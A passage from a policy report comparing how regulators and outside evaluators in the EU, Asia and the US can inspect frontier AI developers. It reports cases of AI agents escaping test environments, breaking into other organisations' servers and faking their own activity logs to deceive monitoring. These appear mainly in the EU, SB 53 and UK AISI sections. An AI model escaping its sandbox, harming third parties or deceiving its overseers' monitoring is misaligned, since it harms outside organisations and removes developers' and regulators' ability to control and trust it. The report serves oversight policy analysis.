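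A withdrawal ordered by the Commission would also apply only to the EU market. The company could keep training the model in the United States and using it internally, whereas the NRC can shut down a reactor.

### Can officials enter the building?

The EU AI Office does not appear to have the power to inspect developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 covers access to the model through "appropriate technical means and tools", but Articles 91 to 93 and the implementing regulation do not provide for officials to enter premises, search for records or question staff. The regulation's mention of access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" a model is weak grounds for visiting a data centre, because the regulation can only fill in the details of Article 92, and EU laws that allow such visits normally say so explicitly.

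Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets European Commission officials enter the premises of a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can examine and copy records, seal rooms, question staff, and require the company to explain its algorithms, data handling and business practices. The Commission has no equivalent right to visit a frontier AI developer to find out how it controls its most dangerous model.

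In July 2026, the EU gave the AI Office very similar powers over AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, and its inspection powers took effect on 2 August. They let officials of the AI Office:

- enter an operator's business premises, land or property in the EU
- examine and copy books, data and other records, however the company stores them
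- ask staff for explanations and record the answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

If a company obstructs the visit, the national authorities must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't decide whether the inspection is needed. The office must inform the member state's authority beforehand, but doesn't have to warn the company. The inspection power derives from an older EU regulation on product safety checks, which expressly allows unannounced visits. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company submits.

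This is full inspection, but it covers AI systems and not the models inside them. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in medical devices and in critical infrastructure. Most frontier developers sell a chatbot based on their own model, so the new powers apply to them.

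These inspection powers cover AI developers, but not for the purposes most relevant to severe risk. The duties that already apply to AI systems include bans on certain practices and rules about telling people when they are dealing with AI. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the EU AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An official could therefore enter a developer's Dublin office to check its safeguards against fake nude images, but could not use the same power to check whether the company had followed its safety framework before releasing a model.

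The two subjects may overlap in practice. An official examining how a company filters harmful images may meet the same engineers, and see some of the same monitoring software, as one investigating cyberattacks. The regulation restricts the use of what she learns to "the purpose of this Regulation", which may be broad enough to cover a case about the model. But she has to tell the company the subject and purpose of her visit, and a court would probably object if the AI Office used a question about images as a pretext to search for something else.

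The new power also covers only premises in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, so Mistral, a French developer, is more exposed to inspection than its larger competitors. The regulation does allow remote inspections, and an official in a European office might be able to examine records that a company stores elsewhere, but she couldn't watch a safety team at work in California. The EU could make access to laboratories abroad a condition of selling a model in Europe, as the FDA does with foreign factories, but it hasn't done so.

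Hungary has proposed placing teams inside AI laboratories, which would require more than the AI Office's present powers over models.

### The first four months

The AI Office prefers to start by talking to developers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission's published answer to a question about what would change in August, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first tool of choice. The Office had held these dialogues for the previous year and planned to continue or even intensify them. It would use its formal powers where dialogue wasn't enough.

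It makes sense to start with voluntary meetings because the rules are new, some technical questions are unsettled, and a company's engineers will probably explain more in a working meeting than its lawyers will in a formal reply. But the approach resembles bank supervision and could lead to the same deference as at the New York Fed, because an office that relies on voluntary meetings has a reason to avoid tough questions.

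Most of the relevant developers have signed the Commission's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust and fewer requests for information than companies that don't sign. This gives developers a reason to sign and saves the AI Office time. But signing is weak evidence of good practice, and the NRC gave the Davis-Besse plant too little attention partly because it trusted the owner.

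The Commission sent the first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, under the title "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because the July regulation on AI systems lets a company decline a "simple request", although any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91 doesn't distinguish simple requests from other requests, and it requires an answer. In practice, the Commission seems to leave itself the option of sending a second request before it fines a company that doesn't respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which is based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

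Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including through cybersecurity and physical protection. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The Commission sent these questions to only some of the most advanced developers because it had already been in close contact with others. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

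These are sensible questions, and several concern practice inside the company, but the answers are still the companies' own descriptions. A nuclear inspector can check whether a door is locked by trying the handle. The AI Office can ask for the lock's specifications, a photograph and the entry records, but it has no right under the rules on models to inspect the door in person.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’*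 (2026) reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel the same day that the questions about security included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

To evaluate a model for compliance, the AI Office must first find that the information it gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient". Documents that a company volunteered don't obviously count as information gathered under that article, so the office may have needed to send a formal request before it could test the models itself on this ground.

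In November, the Commission chose to ask OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, according to a report summarised by Uuk. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. By 6 December, the Commission was assessing the replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

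The Commission had not announced any evaluation of a model by then. The organisers of November's open letter to EU leaders were still urging it to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission could have started an evaluation without telling the public, and four months is a short time for a new regulator. But it can test a model without first opening a formal investigation, so the procedure doesn't require it to wait. So far, the AI Office is publicly known to have checked frontier developers' claims only by asking questions and receiving answers.

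Staffing may explain some of the caution. Shortly before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, Stan reported that it had a team of 36 to enforce the Act. The FAA had 47 people overseeing Boeing alone. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The July regulation requires the AI Office to receive adequate resources, including enough permanent technical experts, but it doesn't specify how many and leaves the budget to the usual negotiations. It also made the office responsible for many more AI systems.

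A small team can do a lot when there are only a few frontier developers. The AI Office can also hire outside experts, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. But evaluating a model using its weights, source code and internal access would be a large project, and developers release new models every few months. A team of 36 that also has to read answers about copyright from more than 30 companies can't do many of these evaluations at once.

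### Does the law cover a model that is still being tested?

An OpenAI agent's escape from a testing environment raised the question of whether the AI Office had any right to ask about it. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this exemption puts the companies' tests outside the Office's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the dispute as one over whether the Act covers rogue models that escape from testing.

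The plain wording supports the lawyers' argument. Lawmakers wanted to let researchers experiment without completing paperwork for every prototype, and a safety test is clearly a form of testing. If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the AI Office has no power over the period when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

The exemption ends when the model goes on sale, so it wouldn't protect a company that was testing a model it had already released. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and that phrase might cover an agent that attacks another company's computers. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system, not for accidents.

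Some of the Act's duties start before a model is released. According to the Commission's published answer on its powers, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. That duty would make little sense if the law ignored a model until its launch. A developer also cannot properly assess a released model's risks if it leaves out what happened during testing. The Commission could therefore ask about a model's escape during a test as evidence of how the company manages risk for the models it sells, even if the test itself was exempt.

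This last argument seems strong enough to support requests for information, but it would be harder to use to demand the weights of a model that the company has never released and says it never will. The Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision, and nobody has yet brought such a case before it. The uncertainty matters most for models that a company uses only internally.

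### South Korea and China

Under Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, the Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate an AI company if it suspects certain violations or receives a complaint. Its officials can enter the company's offices and examine its books, documents and other materials, and the ministry can order the company to stop or correct a violation. The law also covers foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or Korean users, but Korean officials can't force entry to offices abroad.

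Korean officials can investigate failures to manage the risks of very large models, among other violations. These risk-management duties apply only to systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations that also meet other criteria, so few if any companies have to comply. Under Korea's general law on administrative investigations, officials normally have to give seven days' written notice, unless they fear that the company will destroy evidence. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

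When the law took effect, the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. It also said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. The ministry has therefore probably not yet used its right of entry on a frontier developer.

Article 19 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which date from August 2023, lets the authorities inspect these services and requires companies to cooperate. A company must explain where its training data came from, how much it used, how people labelled the data and how its algorithms work. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or to American models that nobody offers there.

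Chinese officials have examined models in person. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was testing companies' models before release by asking the models many questions. An employee of one company said a special team had come to its office and did the review in a conference room. The company failed the first time and got no clear explanation, and the process took months.

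Many of the questions covered politically sensitive subjects and tested whether the model's answers reflected "core socialist values". This met most of the six tests for a real inspection, since the officials came to the company, chose the questions and could block the release. But it was largely an inspection for censorship. Inspectors find only the kinds of problem they look for, so a model could pass and still help somebody attack a power grid.

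### The six tests applied

The table applies the six tests to the legal powers in each regime. It separates the EU's rules on general-purpose models from its rules on AI systems because the AI Office's rights differ so much between them.

| Test | EU: models | EU: systems | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access without consent | To documents and the model, but not premises | Yes, including premises in the EU | Yes, after a suspected violation or complaint | Yes, companies must cooperate |
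| Inspector chooses what to see | Yes for the model; the company retrieves the documents | Yes, within the stated purpose | Yes, within the suspected violation | Yes, in broad terms |
| Unannounced or continuous presence | No, but officials can hide which tests they run | Unannounced visits allowed | Usually seven days' notice | Not specified |
| Sight of practice | The model and its hosting systems, but not staff at work | Premises, records and staff | Premises and records | Data, algorithms and the model's answers |
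| Enough skilled staff | Doubtful: a team of 36 plus outside experts | Doubtful: the same office | Unclear | Unclear |
| Power to order a fix or a stop | Yes, for the EU market | Yes, for the EU market | Yes, but with tiny fines | Yes, for services in China |

The EU's rules on models work best where AI differs most from the older industries. The Commission can find out from Brussels what a model does when its filters are removed, which an inspection of the developer's offices would not show. The FDA, by contrast, cannot examine a factory's entire production process from Washington.

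The rules are least effective at revealing the company's own conduct. An evaluation could show that a model helps with cyberattacks, but it couldn't easily show that the developer had known this for three months, that a manager had shortened the tests to meet a launch date, or that nobody reads the alerts from the monitoring software. Officials discovered comparable facts at Ranbaxy by arriving on a day when they weren't expected and opening drawers.

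More staff wouldn't fix this, because granting the missing rights would require changing the law. But the AI Office could do much more with the rights it has. Like a Gujarat backcheck, a single evaluation that repeated a developer's published safety tests on the same model would show every developer that the office might check their figures too.

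## What can California and other US authorities check under present law?

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, where EU officials have no right of entry. California officials have no general right to enter and check a safety framework either. The state requires developers to publish some documents and file others, and its Attorney General can sue over false ones. The Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can also compel companies to hand over evidence, but so far they have done so only after something went wrong. Illinois now requires yearly audits by private outsiders.

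### What SB 53 makes companies write

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. Each of these "frontier developers" must publish a basic report with every new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue including that of their affiliates, must also have a safety framework.

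The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

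The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by saying that it rarely uses them.

A large developer must comply with whatever framework it publishes, so a cautious company has a reason to promise very little. A developer can be shown to have broken a specific commitment such as "all internal use of our strongest model is logged and reviewed", while "we take a risk-based approach to monitoring" commits it to almost nothing.

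Companies can black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, which could help an investigator, who would at least know that the missing text still exists.

The law is most ambitious in covering developers' internal use of their models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover if the company never releases the model. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. But the developer writes the summary, and it can choose a different "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these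 filings could become a formality unless the office analyses them in ways that improve its understanding of the risks.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
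- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three listed events: the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

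The developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These definitions leave out a great deal. If spies copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft alone wouldn't be reportable. But serious warning signs can appear long before anybody is hurt, as they did at Davis-Besse.

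The weakness became obvious after OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test in the summer of 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

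Snow was clearly right about the first three categories, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is a much closer call. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack. KQED reported that they were told to hack but not to break into another company's servers. A different official could reasonably have decided that the episode showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

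The developer makes that judgement first. If it decides that an incident falls below the threshold, it files nothing, and the state may never learn of the incident. OpenAI published its own account of this hack. In August it also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### What happens to a report in Sacramento

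Developers report incidents through an online portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can use it too. The office must review every report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

SB 53 doesn't specify how many people should read the reports or what they should know about AI. The office has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who joined after working on a report about the law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. But the office mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticised the law for creating no dedicated regulator and spreading the work among several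 bodies.

Suppose a developer's quarterly summary states that it has assessed the risk of its strongest model evading oversight and found it to be low. An official who reads this can ask how the company tested this and who checked the results, but SB 53 doesn't oblige the company to answer, send the full assessment or let her visit. The ban on false statements covers any material claim a frontier developer makes about catastrophic risk, so the company must not mislead her if it does answer, and a company with something to hide is safer not answering.

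She may also have trouble getting help. The office can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. The provision that allows this doesn't mention the summaries of internal risk, and the office must restrict those to staff with a specific need to know. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a summary might describe a weakness that a hacker could use. But it means that very few people will be able to notice when something in a summary doesn't make sense.

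From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The information will be anonymous and combined, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as CalMatters points out. If few events meet the definition of an incident, the report will contain little, so an almost empty report would not show that little went wrong in 2026.

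By the same date, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which has caused the most trouble.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can only read the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report (Ziosi, 2026), is accurate in saying that the law trusts companies to design their own precautions, but generous in saying that it gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. The report does accept that California needs stronger outside assessment and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

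### The employees who might tell

With no inspectors, the state relies heavily on insiders. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who reports a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or somebody with authority inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

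SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on a product team who discovers that nobody has switched on the logging software would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of SB 53, though it may help her less if what she has seen is dangerous but legal.

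The FDA could act on Dinesh Thakur's warning about Ranbaxy because it could send inspectors to the factory. In California, a tip about an AI laboratory would have to go to the Attorney General, who has lawyers and can issue subpoenas but has no inspectors to send.

### Complaints, fines and a subpoena

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. A court can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a false statement the law prohibits, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't mention them. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover.

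Before the law took effect, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance. The group said the state would have to rely on the press, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first public complaint within weeks, in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. The safeguards were for models with high cybersecurity risk and were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

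A second complaint followed in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires, and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the reports on these models included the tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

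OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published assessments for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices correspond to specific legal requirements. The Midas Project answered that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control. That omission mattered because OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test.

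The Midas Project has the stronger argument. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, SB 53 required it to summarise them in its reports on the models. If it didn't assign them, it didn't do what it promised in its framework. OpenAI might persuade a court that its older assessments are equivalent to assigning tiers for three of the categories, but that would be much harder for loss of control.

The complaint also shows the limits of what outsiders can check. The Midas Project could see that the tiers were missing, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its staff assessed the risk carefully and forgot to publish the result, or never assessed it. If OpenAI had printed "tier one" next to each category, there would have been no complaint, even if nobody had assessed the risk.

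California has not publicly sued or fined any developer under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anybody was complying with the law.

The Attorney General can issue a subpoena without filing a lawsuit. In August, Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and on 29 September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. SB 53 doesn't mention subpoenas, so the power comes from elsewhere in state law and doesn't depend on whether an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

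This is the nearest thing California has to verification. The Attorney General's lawyers can ask for records that OpenAI would rather not send, including records of the tests it ran before the escape and of what its managers knew. SB 53 also applies to internal use, so the lawyers don't face the EU's difficulty over models that are still being tested. But OpenAI's staff still search for the records and hand them over, and the company knows exactly what the state wants to see. Lawyers are also unlikely to open such an investigation into a company where nothing appears wrong, which is where a routine inspection is most useful.

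### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would create a comprehensive federal law on AI. An executive order, such as President Trump's of June 2026, can't by itself give officials a new right to enter private laboratories. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI after the hack, with little success.

The FTC has therefore used its much older and broader authority to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball noted reports at the start of October that the agency was about to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over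 safety incidents* (2026). The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models.

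The power to demand testimony matters because documents rarely record why something was done. An investigator who finds that a safety test ended two days early can ask the person responsible why, and then ask someone else the same question. The EU's AI Office can't do this for general-purpose models. At Boeing, a few direct questions might have revealed the problems with MCAS.

But the FTC has to connect what it finds to consumers. A developer that advertises its agents as secure while knowing that they break out of their restrictions may well have deceived its customers. It is harder to accuse a developer of deception if it trains a dangerous model but keeps it inside the company and advertises nothing. Consumer protection law also gives the FTC no specific standard for how carefully a model should be tested for loss of control. The FTC's investigation could reveal a great deal about what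 happened in 2026, but it doesn't give anyone the job of noticing the next problem early.

### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York and Illinois have laws closely modelled on SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and means of enforcement.

New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. That is a more promising place for the office than an emergency service, because the department already employs people who examine companies. But bank examiners rely on legal rights that come with a banking licence, and AI developers don't need a licence. The RAISE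 Act doesn't require an outside audit, and its means of enforcement closely resemble California's, so the new office will probably also depend on what developers send it.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*). The law requires large developers to undergo an independent audit of their safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). This could matter well beyond Illinois because, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center argues, companies often follow the strictest rule everywhere they operate.

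California has twice come close to requiring yearly outside audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them, along with the ability to shut a model down. A July 2025 version of SB 53 also included yearly audits, delayed to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement before the bill passed.

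The shortage of auditors is an obstacle. Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Accountants know how to check that a company follows its own procedures, but few of them could tell whether a test for loss of control was any good. Most of the people who could tell work for the developers or for research groups that need the developers' goodwill.

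Even with more trained auditors, Illinois should expect some overly favorable reports if it lets each developer pick its own auditor and nobody checks the auditor's work. Gujarat received such reports under its old audit system.

California has begun to prepare for AI audits but does not yet require them. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November, his administration recommended state safety standards, compulsory outside checks throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Legislature would have to pass these proposals.

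### How the American powers score

| Test | California Office of Emergency Services | California Attorney General | FTC | Illinois auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access without consent | No, it receives reports | Yes, to evidence, by subpoena | Yes, to documents and testimony | The audit is compulsory, but the auditors are private |
| Inspector chooses what to see | No | Yes, within an investigation | Yes, within a consumer protection case | Depends on the terms of the audit |
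| Unannounced or continuous presence | No | No | No | No, the audit is yearly |
| Sight of practice | No | Through records | Through records and witnesses | Possible |
| Enough skilled staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Power to order a fix or a stop | No | Can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | Can seek changes to unfair or deceptive practices | No |

None of these authorities can visit a developer unannounced, and none has an official assigned to monitor a developer's daily work. SB 53 also does not let California stop a company from releasing a model or using it internally, however bad the summary of its risks is.

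John Bailey defends the states' approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. He is right that a detailed rulebook written in 2025 would already look dated. But a right to see a company's records doesn't go out of date in the same way, because an inspector can ask for whatever the company is using at the time.

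The state laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. KPMG (2026) warns that the Trump administration may challenge some state AI laws under an earlier executive order. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

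## What do safety institutes and outside evaluators see when companies let them in?

American officials can't routinely enter a frontier AI developer, but developers invite some outsiders in. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reads companies' internal documents and has begun to work inside Anthropic's offices. These evaluators need the company's permission, and the company often has some say over what they publish.

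### Tests by two government institutes

UK AISI is part of Britain's technology ministry, and CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then under a different name, access to major new models before and after release. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Neither institute can demand a model, so the developer decides when to hand one over and in what form.

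These tests can reveal problems the developer's own staff missed. In 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a customer. OpenAI later reported that CAISI had found two security flaws that could let an attacker take control of the agent's session, and that CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and a formal order would probably have taken longer.

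The UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and the institute had deliberately connected it to the internet, as it normally did in such tests. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

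UK AISI reported the incident on 4 August 2026, before Anthropic published its full analysis in October. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to poor operational security and two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its system cards. A reader of those cards would have known about the tendencies, but not what they could lead to on a live network. Anthropic has since reported that, to improve safety, it has slowed down its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

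The test was useful partly because the safeguards were off, so the results reflected the model and not its filters. But officials who remove a model's safeguards need good security of their own, and UK AISI's usual practice contributed to the harm.

### What limited access hides

Evaluators and developers disagree more often about how much access evaluators should get than about whether they should get any. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a company can limit: access to the model, information about it, and time.

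With "black-box" access, an evaluator can put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. "White-box" access covers everything, including the ability to train the model further. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

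| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

Limited access mainly causes false negatives, where a model has a dangerous capability but the evaluator doesn't find it. Suppose a model gives a working answer to a dangerous question once in every 50 attempts, on average. An evaluator with time for 20 attempts has about a 67% chance of never seeing that answer (0.98^20). With 200 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 2%. An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities may be able to estimate how likely a rare answer is before it appears.

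Evaluators can also mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. They can avoid this if the developer gives them access to a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse requests. The model's written reasoning can help too, because it may show whether the model failed at the task or held back.

A test result means little unless evaluators know how the test was run. If a developer reports a reassuring score, evaluators need to know which version of the model it tested and how many times. They also need continued access to that version. Otherwise they can't repeat the test, and the developer could publish only its best runs.

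Evaluators usually have days rather than weeks to test a model. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. A short visit isn't necessarily a bad one, since an FDA inspection of a drug factory typically takes three to seven days. But FDA inspectors examine existing records, while AI evaluators often have to design tests for a model they have never seen, run them and work out why some failed.

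Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. An outsider with grey-box access can sometimes work out a model's size and design, and one who works with several companies may carry ideas between them. Helping evaluators also takes time from engineers who are busy preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms on the company's premises and logs of what visitors open. That seems right for documents, but some of the newer tools for studying a model without seeing its secrets are still too slow for very large computations.

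### Thirty days before release

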